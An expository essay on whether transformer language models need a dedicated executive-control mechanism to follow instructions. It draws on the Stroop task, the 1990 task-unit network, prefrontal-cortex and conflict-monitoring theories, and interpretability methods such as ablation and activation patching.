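# Whether Instruction Following Needs a Dedicated Control Mechanism in Neural Networks

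## The Stroop task, the transformer and three meanings of the claim

The Stroop task is a test from experimental psychology in which people see colour words in coloured ink and either read the word or name the ink. If the word GREEN appears in red ink, the right answer is "red" when the instruction is to name the ink and "green" when it is to read the word. The card is the same in both cases, so the right answer depends only on the instruction. Reading is the prepotent response, the one that practice has made strongest, because a literate adult has read far more words than they have named inks. Executive control is the capacity to act on a goal or instruction when a stronger habit favours another response. A person who follows the instruction to name the ink and says "red" has exercised it.

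Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, follow instructions too, and nearly all of them are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. It is an open question whether they need a dedicated control mechanism to do so, meaning a part whose job is to make processing follow the current task. The question has a fairly long history. In 1990 a small neural network performed the Stroop task using separate units to represent the two tasks. Nobody built such units into the transformer. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, concluded from Stroop tests that the design lacks executive control, and they published a fuller version of the study in 2026. Their conclusion can mean several things, and evidence for one may not support another.

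### What people do on the task

Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, timed 100 students as they named the colours of 100 items. They averaged 63.3 seconds when the items were solid squares and 110.3 seconds, 74 percent longer, when the items were colour words printed in conflicting ink. Another 70 students, asked to read the words instead, took only 2.3 seconds longer to read 100 colour words in conflicting ink than in black, a difference too small to be reliable. MacLeod (1991), in *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*, reported a repeat of both experiments with nearly the same result (59.8 against 102.3 seconds for naming colours, and no reliable difference for reading).

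The conflict mostly slows people down, and they still get nearly every item right. Studies of language models usually count errors, since a model has no obvious equivalent of a reaction time. This makes people and models difficult to compare.

Stroop's own tests had no congruent trials, on which word and ink agree (RED in red ink). Later researchers added them and often found that agreement speeds up colour naming, though by much less than conflict slows it. Parris, Hasshim and colleagues (2021), in *The loci of Stroop effects*, use "congruency effect" for the difference between incongruent (conflicting) and congruent trials, and point out that it mixes the cost of conflict with the benefit of agreement. Congruent trials are also a weak test of obedience, because someone who forgot the instruction and read the word would score perfectly.

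Colour naming loses to reading, but it can beat a less practised habit. *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990), which introduced the network with task units, relies heavily on an experiment in which people learned to call arbitrary shapes by colour names. After a day of practice, conflicting ink colours slowed the naming of shapes, while the shapes had no effect on the naming of inks. After 20 days, the pattern had reversed. Which response is prepotent therefore depends on training history. A language model's training history is very different from a person's, so researchers have to measure which response is prepotent in the model.

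Some evidence suggests that the conflict is between tasks as well as between answers. Parris and colleagues review findings that a word unrelated to colour, such as "table", slows ink naming more than a row of x's does. They propose that any word-like string triggers the task of reading, which then competes with the task of naming the colour. They call this task conflict and argue that people resolve it separately from the conflict between "red" and "green".

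### The parts of a transformer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and this vector is the start of the residual stream at that position. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next.

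Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. For every position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, and so gets a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query q at the position it is updating with the key kⱼ at each position j up to and including that one. The weight that position j receives is

aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ / √d),

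where d is the length of the query vector and the sum runs over all the positions available. The weights add up to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, which one more matrix maps back into the residual stream. Queries and keys therefore settle where information comes from, and values settle what arrives. The other main component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, works on each position by itself: it expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result, so it can transform information but cannot fetch any from elsewhere in the text.

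Suppose a prompt describes the card in words, with "word: GREEN" and "ink: red", and then asks for the ink colour. At the final position, an attention head might form a query that reflects the word "ink" in the question. If the key at "red" reflects the label in front of it, the two match, and the head copies "red" forward. Here the instruction is a piece of text that shapes a query, and nothing in the architecture distinguishes it from the material it applies to. Chat systems do put special markers around a user's message, but these are tokens as well. A central question in the dispute is whether such matching amounts to control or is just retrieval that happens to give the right answer.

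Models learn to treat some text as an instruction mostly in a later stage of training. A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and at that point it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers then train it further on instructions paired with good responses, which is known as instruction tuning. This changes the numbers in the model's existing matrices but typically adds no new component, so there is no obvious place to look for whatever makes the model follow instructions.

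### Removing and copying activations

Researchers use ablation to find out what a component does. They remove its contribution, either by setting its output to zero or by replacing it with its average over many prompts, and see what fails. If a model without one particular head answered "green" when asked for the ink colour, but still read words and recognised colours correctly, then the head mattered for following the instruction and not for processing the content. This inference can be wrong because another component may compensate for the missing head, which hides its importance. A crude removal may also put the network into a state that never occurred in training and disrupt functions unrelated to the head.

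Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another. For example, prompt A describes the word BLUE in yellow ink and asks for the ink colour, and the model answers "yellow". Prompt B describes the word GREEN in red ink and asks for the word, and the model answers "green". A researcher saves the output of one attention head at the last token of prompt A, then runs prompt B and overwrites the same head's output with the saved one. If the answer stays "green", that output is not enough to switch the task. If the answer becomes "yellow", the head was carrying the answer to prompt A. If it becomes "red", a colour that does not appear in prompt A, the patch transferred the task, and the rest of the network applied it to prompt B.

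If both prompts had described the same card, a patch that carried the task and a patch that carried the answer would both have produced "red", and the experiment could not have distinguished them.

### Three claims under one name

"Transformers lack executive control" can stand for any of these:

1. The design claim: nobody built a part for control into the architecture.
2. The learning claim: no part of a trained transformer has come to do that job.
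3. The comparison claim: what a trained transformer has learned for the job is weaker than human control, or works in fewer situations.

Patel and colleagues move between these meanings. In the preprint they write that executive control "is lacking in artificial attention architecture", which sounds like the design claim, but they use it to explain failures in behaviour. The abstract of the 2026 version, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, begins with the lack of "an explicit architecture" for control and ends with the finding that transformer attention is "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflict over long contexts. Getting from the lack of an explicit architecture to a fundamental limit requires a separate argument.

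The design claim is true. The specification of the standard transformer includes attention heads, MLP layers and some bookkeeping, none of which is designed specifically for control. But the claim is less informative than it sounds, because the specification leaves out nearly everything a trained model can do. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an internal direction in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures. Training produced this direction and millions of others without engineers building them in. If a representation of a bridge can arise in this way, we can infer very little from the lack of a built-in representation of the task about whether a trained model has one.

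The learning claim is about what training produced, so testing it requires examining the model's internals. Finding an activation that differs between "name the ink" and "read the word" is only a first step, because the two prompts contain different words and some activations are bound to differ. Beckmann and Queloz make the general point that an activation can correlate with something without the model using it to represent that thing. For the bridge, the evidence of use came from steering, which means changing a model's behaviour while it runs by altering its activations. When researchers forced the bridge direction to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. The corresponding evidence for control would be an activation that switches the task when a researcher inserts it and returns the model to its habitual response when a researcher removes it.

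Stroop scores alone cannot settle the learning claim. A model that fails on long lists may have a control mechanism that stops working under load, and a model that succeeds may have learned a separate trick for each familiar instruction, with no common mechanism. Failure to find a mechanism inside the model is also hard to interpret, because researchers test only the components and prompts they thought to try.

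Behaviour is the right kind of evidence for the comparison claim if people and models do nearly the same task. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) a written Stroop task and compared them with published human data. Human accuracy fell from 97.6 percent on congruent trials to 92.5 percent on incongruent ones, while the models' average fell from 92.6 to 55.5 percent. On incongruent trials, the models answered with the word itself 37.6 percent of the time, against 4.2 percent for people. The gap is large and in the direction the comparison claim predicts. But the written version replaces ink with a colour label, so a model chooses between two pieces of text, while a person chooses between a word and a colour. Small changes to the task matter even for people. Parris and colleagues cite experiments in which colouring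 a single letter instead of the whole word shrank or removed the Stroop effect.

*AI fails classic attention test*, the PNAS Nexus press release for the 2026 study, compares people and models on long lists, where people stay accurate and the tested models did not. This gap was found in particular models in a particular setting. Establishing it as a limit of the transformer itself would require showing that it persists with better training and larger models, or finding the mechanism that produces it.

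### What would count as a counterpart of the task units

The learning claim also needs a standard, because "a part that does the job of control" is so vague that almost any result could satisfy it. Four criteria make it more precise. Separateness and bias come from the 1990 model, and persistence and adjustment come from later theory.

Separateness means that the network represents the task apart from the content. Cohen and colleagues gave each task its own unit, separate from the units for colours and words. In a transformer, the equivalent could be a pattern across many components rather than a single unit or head, provided the pattern for "name the ink" is the same whether the word is GREEN or BLUE. Cohen and colleagues wrote that attention does not necessarily require "a unique or even distinct component of processing", so requiring an anatomically separate module would be stricter than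 their own theory.

The bias criterion is that the representation should favour one pathway over its competitor without supplying the answer. In the 1990 model, a task unit sent an equally strong signal to every unit in the pathway it supported, so it could not favour red over green. The paper calls this effect "strictly modulatory". The patching experiment with the blue and yellow card tests this criterion. An activation fails if it carries "yellow" with it, even if it reliably changes the output.

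Persistence means that the influence lasts as long as the task does. The 1990 model received the task as an outside input and did not simulate how a brain might hold on to it. Later accounts placed this function in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, simulated prefrontal neurons actively maintain "word reading" or "color naming" and send support to the matching pathway. Roughly as one would expect, patients with prefrontal damage tend to fall back on frequent actions and neglect verbal instructions, according to *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*. In a transformer, unlike a brain, the instruction stays in the text, and attention heads can return to it at every new item. It seems fair to count that as persistence if the instruction still biases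 processing at the fortieth word of a list.

Adjustment means that control grows stronger when conflict arises. In *Easy to process, hard to control*, the Stroop effect was smaller when most trials were incongruent than when most were congruent. Many theorists interpret this pattern as people tightening their control after repeated conflict, but Parris and colleagues note a continuing dispute over whether such findings require top-down control at all. This is partly because in many Stroop experiments a word appears more often in its own colour than in any other, so people can learn to predict the ink from the word, and the effect shrinks when experimenters remove that correlation. The evidence for adjustment is therefore less settled than the evidence for the other criteria. The 1990 model would not meet this criterion, since nothing in the network detected conflict or increased the activity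 of the task units in response. A transformer component that met only the criteria of separateness and bias would still be a counterpart of those units, though not of everything that psychologists now mean by executive control.

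## 1990: task units that bias a pathway

The network that Cohen and colleagues built for the Stroop task has twelve units. Six take input: two represent ink colours (red and green), two represent words (RED and GREEN), and two, called task demand units, represent tasks (name the colour, read the word). Four intermediate units form two pathways, one pair for colours and one pair for words. Both pathways end at the same two response units, "red" and "green", where they can conflict. Each task demand unit connects only to the intermediate pair of one pathway.

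### How the units work

An intermediate or response unit adds up the activity it receives, multiplying each input by the strength (weight) of its connection, and then adds a constant called its bias:

netⱼ(t) = biasⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ(t).

It does not respond to this sum at once. It keeps a running average,

mⱼ(t) = τ · netⱼ(t) + (1 − τ) · mⱼ(t − 1),

and with τ = 0.1 the average moves a tenth of the way towards the current input at each step. The logistic function then turns the average into an activation between 0 and 1:

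aⱼ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−mⱼ(t))).

If the input stays constant, the average converges to it and the activation settles, so a worked example can skip the averaging and use the settled values.

Reaction times come from two accumulators, one for each response, which start every trial at zero. At each step, the accumulator for response i grows by a random amount with mean 0.1 × (aᵢ − aⱼ), where aᵢ is the activation of that response's unit and aⱼ is the activation of the other response unit. The first accumulator to reach 1.0 determines the response, and the number of steps, rescaled to milliseconds, is the model's reaction time. When the two response units are nearly tied, the accumulators grow slowly, so conflict slows the response even when it is correct. The 1990 paper gives the standard deviation of the random amounts as 0.1. Wiles, Chenery and colleagues, in *Effects of Damage to the CDM Stroop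 Model*, treat this as an error and use 0.01.

Cohen and colleagues trained the network by backpropagation, which compares the output with the right answer and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. Each training example used only one pathway. For instance, an example might have red ink, no word, and the colour task unit switched on. Word examples came up ten times as often as colour examples, because people have had more practice at reading. (Ratios from 5:1 to 20:1 gave similar results once other parameters were adjusted to match.) No training example had both a word and a colour, although training continued until the network answered cards with both correctly. The network could therefore follow the instruction under conflict because of how the task units connect to the pathways, not because it had practised resolving conflict.

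### How an added input can act as a gain control

A task unit adds the same input to both units of its pathway. This can select a pathway because each unit's response follows a logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the effect of an input depends on where the unit already is on the curve. In a purely linear network, the added input would be useless for selection because red ink would change the pathway's activity by the same amount with or without it.

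All four intermediate units have a bias of −4, which puts them on the flat part of the logistic curve when nothing else is active. Each task unit sends +4 to the two intermediate units in its own pathway, which cancels the bias and brings their net input to zero, where the curve is steepest. The slope is a(1 − a), where a is the unit's activation. It is 0.25 at a net input of zero and about 0.018 at −4, so a very small signal has roughly fourteen times as much effect in the selected pathway as in the other.

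The model's real inputs are large enough to move a unit well along the curve, and their gain is smaller. Red ink adds 2.2 to the intermediate unit for red and subtracts 2.2 from the one for green. The two units settle at 0.90 and 0.10 with the colour task on, and at 0.14 and 0.002 with it off. The ink and the connections are the same in both cases, but the pathway passes on a difference nearly six times as large when the task unit is active.

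When the task unit is on and no card is present, both colour units rest at 0.5. Each excites its own response as strongly as it inhibits the other response, so their effects cancel at the response units. The task unit therefore meets the bias criterion exactly.

The unselected pathway stays quiet because of its resting bias, and the active task unit does not suppress it. Cohen and colleagues called this a simplification and suspected that attention in people both excites the relevant pathway and inhibits its competitor.

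### One conflict trial, worked through

Suppose the word GREEN appears in red ink and the instruction is to name the colour. After training, the connections in the colour pathway have a strength of 2.2 from input to intermediate units and 1.3 from intermediate units to responses. The corresponding strengths in the word pathway are 2.6 and 2.5. In both pathways, connections are positive between matching units and negative between mismatched ones.

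The colour pathway has the help of the task unit:

- intermediate unit for red: 2.2 + 4 − 4 = 2.2, activation 0.90
- intermediate unit for green: −2.2 + 4 − 4 = −2.2, activation 0.10
- contribution to "red": 1.3 × (0.90 − 0.10) = +1.04

The word pathway has only its bias:

- intermediate unit for GREEN: 2.6 − 4 = −1.4, activation 0.198
- intermediate unit for RED: −2.6 − 4 = −6.6, activation 0.001
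- contribution to "red": 2.5 × (0.001 − 0.198) = −0.49

The net input to "red" is therefore +0.55, and the net input to "green" is −0.55. The network names the ink correctly, but the word reduces the net input to "red" by almost half, from the +1.04 it would be with no word on the card. With the word RED, it would be +1.53.

If we ignore noise and the time that activations take to build up, the accumulator needs about 21 steps to reach threshold with no word, 37 with the conflicting word and 16 with the matching one. Conflict adds about 16 steps, while agreement removes only about 5. People show the same asymmetry. In this example, most of the asymmetry arises in the accumulator, because the time to threshold is inversely proportional to the gap between the two response units. Cohen and colleagues explain it mainly by the curve of the response units, which flattens towards the top, so that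 extra support raises activation by less than lost support lowers it. That curve contributes little here, since the gap shrinks by 0.21 under conflict and grows by 0.17 under agreement, which is nearly symmetrical.

Reading the same card aloud is much easier. When the word-reading task unit is on, the word pathway gives "green" an input of +2.15, and the red ink subtracts only 0.18, which adds less than one step to the reaction time.

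*Learning and Automaticity* (McAuley and Wiles, 1998), a teaching version of the model, lists the human response times that the original was meant to match. People took 650 milliseconds to name a colour with no word, 860 with a conflicting word and 570 with a matching one. The corresponding times for reading were 450, 460 and 445. The full simulation, with noise and gradual build-up, reproduced the whole pattern: reading was faster than naming, words affected naming, inks had almost no effect on reading, and a conflicting word slowed naming more than a matching word sped it up.

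### Turning the task signal down

The task input is 4 when the task unit is fully active. Lowering it weakens the instruction without changing anything else in the network. The table gives the net input to "red" when the ink is red and the instruction is to name the colour. The network outputs "red" if this number is positive and "green" if it is negative.

| Task input | No word | Matching word (RED) | Conflicting word (GREEN) |
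|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.04 | +1.53 | +0.55 |
| 2 | +0.70 | +1.19 | +0.20 |
| 1 | +0.40 | +0.89 | −0.10 |
| 0 | +0.18 | +0.67 | −0.31 |

With half the task input, the network still outputs the ink color of the conflict card, but by less than half the margin at full strength. With a quarter of the input, it outputs the word instead. The switch happens at an input of about 1.3, a third of full strength.

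At a task input of 1, the instruction still has an effect. The colour pathway contributes 0.40 to the right answer, more than twice the 0.18 it contributes with no instruction, but this is not enough to outweigh the word. A Stroop error can therefore come from a weak control signal as well as a missing one, and someone who saw only the answers could not tell which. The obvious way to distinguish them is to look for the signal inside the network, or to strengthen it and see whether the right answer returns. The same applies to a language model that reads the word when asked for the ink colour.

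The answers in the other two columns are correct at every level, including zero, so plain colour patches are as weak a test of instruction following as congruent words.

Whether a task signal is strong enough also depends on the habit it has to overcome. Suppose the task input stays at its full strength of 4, but further training on reading strengthens the connections from the word pathway to the responses. Once those connections pass about 5.3, roughly double their trained value, the network responds with the conflicting word. Two networks with identical control units could therefore behave differently because one had more training on reading.

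The weak-signal account has some trouble explaining how quickly people make errors. In the model, answers near the changeover are slow because the response units are almost tied. By the same rough calculation as before, the network takes about 100 steps to name the ink at a task input of 2 and about 200 to read the word by mistake at an input of 1. Wiles and colleagues tried to simulate people with very mild Alzheimer's disease, who make this mistake more often and typically make it quickly. Damaging the network reproduced much of the pattern in their reaction times but not these errors. When one response unit is well ahead of the other, its accumulator grows while the other's shrinks, and a wrong answer is nearly impossible. A time limit could make the model produce some errors, but Wiles and colleagues accept that it would do so for the wrong reason. Fast misreadings seem to require something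 the model lacks, perhaps a control signal that varies from trial to trial or arrives late.

They also found that the network showed less interference than the 1990 paper reported when it had unlimited time to settle after the task unit came on and before the card appeared. Twelve steps of settling gave the closest match. Presumably the word pathway then has too little time to fall to its insensitive resting level. Slowing the uptake of the instruction further increased both interference and facilitation without affecting colour naming when there was no word. The same task unit, with the same connections, therefore controls behaviour less well when it has had less time to act.

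### Practice, timing and reduced attention

Cohen and colleagues wanted to show that a single quantity, the strength of a pathway, could explain speed, interference and the need for attention. The older view was that reading is automatic and needs no attention, while colour naming is a different kind of process that requires control.

Their best evidence was a simulation of the shape-naming experiment. They added an untrained shape pathway to the network and gave it as many practice trials per shape as the participants had: 72 by the first test, 504 by the second and 2,520 by the third. The model reproduced the reversal seen in people. Colour naming seemed automatic when it competed with a new habit and controlled when it competed with a well-practised one, although its mechanism did not change.

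The model matched people less well midway through training. After 504 trials, people showed substantial interference in both directions, while the model showed little in either. The worked example suggests why. A competing pathway with the same weights as the colour pathway would pass on only 0.18 when unselected, against 1.04 from the selected pathway. In this model, a competitor must be clearly stronger than the selected pathway to interfere much, which the human data do not support.

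Another simulation tested whether words interfere with colour naming simply because reading finishes first. If so, showing the colour well before the word should make the colour interfere with reading. In people it does not, even when the colour appears 400 milliseconds earlier, and in the model the effect was small because the colour pathway is weak however early it starts. But when the word came first, the model predicted that interference would grow the longer the word had been visible, whereas in people it shrinks.

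Cohen and colleagues suggested that people might become habituated to the early words. Roelofs (2003), in *Goal-Referenced Selection of Verbal Action*, tested this with 24 Dutch speakers. Conflicting words slowed colour naming by 91 milliseconds when word and colour appeared together, and by 27 milliseconds when the word came 400 milliseconds earlier. The model predicts about 150 milliseconds in the second case. Habituation would require the 27-millisecond effect to start high and fall over thirty repetitions, which it did not. This is a fairly serious failure of the model, because it suggests that people can discount information they have already seen, while the model keeps accumulating it.

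Lowering the activation of the task units to simulate reduced attention lengthened reaction times on both tasks. Even reading slowed, which counts against the idea that an automatic process is independent of attention. Colour naming needed more task-unit activation than reading to reach the same speed, and it needed more when it competed with a word than when it competed with a barely practised shape. The amount of control a task requires therefore depends partly on what it competes with.

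### What the model left out

Cohen and colleagues assume that "some other module" has already interpreted the instruction and switched on the right task unit, so the network itself never receives an instruction. This assumption is reasonable for a study of how attention affects processing, but it leaves out a large part of what a language model has to do. A transformer receives "name the ink colour" as a string of tokens and must itself produce whatever then serves as the task unit.

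Cohen and colleagues also set the connections from the task units by hand, at exactly the strength that cancels the bias, and kept the connections and the bias fixed during training. In a footnote, they mention other simulations in which the network did learn these connections, but they give no details and leave the implications for later work. The 1990 results therefore show that this kind of control is sufficient for Stroop performance, but they are not evidence that training would produce it.

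The network also has no mechanism that sets how active a task unit should be. A 2001 theory added a monitor that increases control after conflict. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007) note that the theory's simulation of the Stroop effect used a later version of this network.

A task unit can only favour a pathway that already exists, and someone who has just learned to call a certain shape "red" does not have one yet. Without an established pathway, the model named shapes much more slowly than people did early in practice. Cohen and colleagues had to add an indirect route, with an extra layer and preset connections, to represent whatever people rely on at first, such as reminding themselves that a shape looks like Florida. They did not claim to have explained that route. Biasing is therefore a theory of how people choose between skills they already have, and following an unpractised instruction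 requires something more.

### Whether attention has to be a separate part

The model has two units that only represent tasks, but the paper treats attention as one more source of input, which provides a lasting context for the signals in a pathway. On this view, attention does not have to be a distinct component.

In the 1990 network, the task units obey the same equations as every other unit and use the same kind of connection. An earlier model by Walter Schneider had used special multiplicative connections for attention, but the 1990 network got a similar effect from ordinary addition and a curved activation function. On this view, a group of units is attentional only because its connections let it modulate another pathway. A network could contain many such groups, and one group might modulate some pathways while carrying content in others.

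The theory requires a signal that differs between instructions and changes how the pathways respond, but it does not require units dedicated to carrying that signal. Without the signal, the network would receive identical input under "name the ink" and "read the word" and would have to give the same answer. Separate task units made the simulation simple and easy to interpret, and Cohen and colleagues similarly gave each colour and word a single unit. They report that preliminary versions with representations spread over many units behaved in much the same way.

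The model's use of addition may be relevant to transformers, because researchers can change the task a transformer performs by adding a vector to its residual stream. Experiments on transformers are needed to determine whether the vector biases a pathway, as the task units do, or supplies the answer.

### More than two possible answers

The basic network has only two possible responses. Kanne and colleagues (1998), in *Explorations of Cohen, Dunbar, and McClelland's (1990) Connectionist Model of Stroop Performance*, extended it to larger sets of colours and compared it with new human data. As the number of possible responses grew, the gap between colour naming and word reading widened in people but narrowed in the model. Kanne and colleagues concluded that reading and colour naming differ in kind, and that no model with identical pathways for both could fully capture the task.

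Cohen, Usher and McClelland (1998) replied in *A PDP Approach to Set Size Effects Within the Stroop Task* that these larger networks had left out part of the theory. (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, was the usual name for this style of network.) In the theory, attention places every relevant unit, including the response units, on the steepest part of its curve. With two responses this happens automatically, because excitation and inhibition from the resting pathway cancel. With four, each intermediate unit excites one response and inhibits three, so the response units rest too low and react slowly. The word pathway pushes them down further because its connections are stronger.

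The 1990 paper had already applied attention to responses. In one experiment, people named pictures of animals while ignoring printed words. A conflicting word slowed them more if it was one of the possible answers (781 milliseconds) than if it named another animal (748). With a slight negative bias on the irrelevant response units, the model produced 777 and 750. For the reply, Cohen and colleagues took the weights of Kanne's four-colour network and calculated the bias needed to bring the relevant response units back to 0.5. They also strengthened the task units' influence and made the units for the irrelevant colours and words less sensitive.

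The new simulation accounted for 91 percent of the variance in human reaction times across sets of two, three and four colours. Averaged over the three types of card and converted to milliseconds, the simulated gap between naming and reading was about 128 ms with two colours and 145 ms with four, so it now grew with the number of colours, as the human gap does. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that the simulation's colour naming still slowed too little as colours were added, that its reading perhaps slowed too much, and that matching words helped it more than they help people.

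The reply preserves the principle but makes it less simple. The required bias on the response units ranged from 1.0 to 2.3. It differed for each combination of task and number of colours, and it depended on the trained weights of the pathway in use. A person worked out these values for the simulation, but a brain or a self-contained network would have to find them itself. Cohen and colleagues call the question of how attention comes to be allocated an open challenge for their theory.

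They made a larger concession, that the architecture of the 1990 network fails when several answers are partly plausible. Evidence for one response directly inhibits the others at the next layer, which works only when there are two opposed answers. If each letter of a smudged word could be either of two letters, the excitation and inhibition reaching every candidate word may cancel, even when only one word fits all the letters. They preferred networks in which units compete within a layer, and had begun to build them. On the original dispute, they agreed that reading and colour naming probably differ in important ways, but doubted that the differences explain the Stroop effect.

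Roelofs questioned whether biasing a pathway is the right account of control, which neither side in this exchange did, because some instructions do not pick out a pathway. If two colour patches appear one after the other and the task is to name the second, both patches go through the colour pathway, and making it more responsive helps the wrong answer as much as the right one. People can do this task, and they show interference while doing it. Giving the first and second patches separate pathways would not fix the model, since the pathways would be about equally strong and would hardly interfere with each other. Roelofs instead proposed a rule that checks whether a candidate answer is the colour of the item named in the goal, and selects it only if it is.

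The objection matters more for language models than for people doing the ordinary Stroop task. In a written version of the task, the word and the ink label pass through the same layers, so there may be no ready-made colour pathway to favour. If a task representation steers attention heads towards the right label, it is still a top-down bias, but it acts on where information comes from rather than on how strongly a whole pathway responds.

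## 2001 to 2006: a monitor, a memory for goals and a dispute about separate controllers

The 1990 network had no mechanism for keeping a task unit active during the task or for setting how active it should be. Two papers published in 2001 offered theories of how the brain does both. Like the 1990 network, these theories gave tasks their own representations, an idea that a later model of coffee making called into question.

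### Task units in the prefrontal cortex

Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, proposed that neurons in the prefrontal cortex serve the same function as the task demand units. Patterns of activity there represent the current goal and the rules for reaching it, and they bias the sensory, memory and motor regions that do the processing. Miller and Cohen's example is a visitor to England who has to look right before crossing the road. The visitor is used to looking left and goes back to doing so as soon as the thought of being in England is no longer active.

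On this theory, the prefrontal cortex influences which path a signal takes from stimulus to response, but the path itself lies outside the region. Miller and Cohen compare the region to a railway switch operator, who sets the route the trains take. They call its role "modulatory rather than transmissive", which is the bias criterion applied to a brain region.

The lesion evidence fits this description fairly well. Patients with frontal damage have difficulty with the Stroop task, especially when the instruction changes often. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, people sort cards by shape, colour or number under a rule that changes from time to time. Patients learn the first rule without much trouble but cannot adapt when it changes. One patient making coffee stirred it before adding the cream. In these cases the parts of the behaviour survive but their coordination fails, as one would expect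 if the damage had removed a bias and left the pathways intact.

Lesions cannot show that the missing signal was sustained activity, so Miller and Cohen also relied on recordings from single neurons in monkeys. In one experiment, monkeys alternated between three rules that used the same pictures and the same eye movements. The activity of over half of the neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex depended on the rule, and in 54 percent even the baseline activity did. In another experiment, monkeys had to remember a picture while they looked at others. Prefrontal neurons maintained activity specific to the remembered picture, but the other pictures easily disrupted the corresponding activity in visual areas.

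These recordings are correlational. For evidence of influence, Miller and Cohen cite an experiment in which researchers cut the fibres between the visual areas of the two hemispheres but left those between the two prefrontal cortices. After a delay, neurons on the side that could not see a cue still came to reflect the picture the monkey had to recall. Cutting the prefrontal fibres as well abolished this activity and disrupted performance. The experiment is good evidence for a top-down route from the prefrontal cortex to visual areas, but weaker evidence for a pure bias, because the signal carried information about a particular picture.

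Support for the separateness criterion is also mixed. When monkeys learned which picture called for which eye movement, the largest group of prefrontal neurons (44 percent) responded to particular combinations, such as picture A with a movement to the left. Miller and Cohen interpreted this as coding of the rule, but such neurons also encode content, whereas the colour-naming unit in the 1990 model was the same for red and green. They also thought it unlikely that different kinds of information would occupy discrete modules within the region. If a language model's task representation were spread over many components and mixed with some content, it would be no less separate than the one in the prefrontal cortex.

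The theory does not easily explain how people can follow so many different instructions. Miller and Cohen give the example "wink whenever I say bumblydoodle", and doubt that the brain has a pattern ready for every such request. They suggest that new patterns form as needed, but say the mechanisms are largely unknown.

They also accept that sustained activity cannot explain every case in which a goal persists. Someone who plans in the morning to buy groceries after work probably does not keep the plan active all day. More likely, the brain stores a link between the plan and the journey home, perhaps with the help of the hippocampus, and the journey reactivates the goal. This is closer than sustained activity to how a transformer returns to an instruction in its text.

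### Measuring conflict

A theory that doesn't explain what triggers control implicitly relies on a homunculus, a little person in the head who knows when to step in. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) tried to remove the homunculus by proposing that the brain detects when control is needed by monitoring conflict, which they defined as the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses.

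For two response units with activations a₁ and a₂, joined by an inhibitory connection of weight w (a negative number), the measure is

conflict = −w · a₁ · a₂.

With more units, the formula sums the products over all pairs. It comes from the physicist John Hopfield, who used it to define the energy of a network.

Suppose w is −2. If "red" has an activation of 0.9 and "green" 0.1, the conflict is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If both are at 0.5, the conflict is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. The total activation is the same in both cases, but the even split produces nearly three times as much conflict. If either unit has an activation of 0, the conflict is 0.

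The measure does not depend on which answer is correct. Swapping the activations of "red" and "green" leaves it at 0.18, and a network that read the word without activating the ink colour at all would register no conflict. The monitor can therefore detect competition between answers, but not an error made without competition. According to Botvinick and colleagues, it still responds to many human errors because people often make them by answering too early. The correct response then becomes active just after the wrong one has been selected, and both are briefly active together.

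Botvinick and colleagues added the measure to three existing models without changing their parameters. In a later version of the 1990 Stroop network, conflict was highest on incongruent trials. In a model of reading, the letters FI followed by two blanks produced more conflict than a complete word, because FISH, FIND and FIRE all became active. In a model of the flanker task, in which people identify the middle letter of a row such as SSHSS, conflict was higher on errors than on correct trials. Brain imaging and electrical recordings had linked all three situations to activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. The situations have little else in common, so it counts in the theory's favour that a single measure covers them.

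The theory also predicts that the cingulate should be most active when control is weak and the wrong response gets through, whereas a region that supplied control should be most active when control is strong. Conflict trials in the Stroop task produced more cingulate activity when they were rare, which is when people are less prepared for them. In another experiment that Miller and Cohen describe, people learned several seconds before each card whether to name the ink color or read the word. During the wait, prefrontal activity rose more for ink naming, while cingulate activity did not differ between the tasks. Once the card appeared, the cingulate responded more to conflict and the prefrontal region did not.

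### From conflict to the next trial

In the second half of their paper, Botvinick and colleagues connected the monitor to the units that provide control:

C(t + 1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β).

Here E(t) is the conflict on trial t, and C is the control signal. The constants α and β convert conflict into the units of control, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old signal remains. Suppose λ = 0.5, α = 2, β = 0 and the control signal is currently 0.6. After a trial with a conflict of 0.18, it falls to 0.3 + 0.18 = 0.48. After a trial with a conflict of 0.50, it rises to 0.3 + 0.50 = 0.80. Control therefore weakens after easy trials and strengthens after hard ones.

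The principle is general, but the loop needed different speeds of adjustment for different tasks. The value of λ was 0.5 for the flanker task and 0.95 for the Stroop task, where control changed only slightly after any one trial and mostly tracked how common conflict had been over many trials.

The signal is also a single number. It can strengthen the current task but cannot select one. Botvinick and colleagues assumed that the instructions had already determined what control should favour. They left open whether the brain's monitor sends more information, such as where the conflict occurred.

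Detecting conflict may require only a simple mechanism. Botvinick and colleagues note that in some simple networks the activity of the strongest output unit would be enough, because a low value means that no answer is clearly ahead. A language model's output probabilities contain similar information. To meet the adjustment criterion, the model would also need to use that information to change how strongly the instruction affects later processing.

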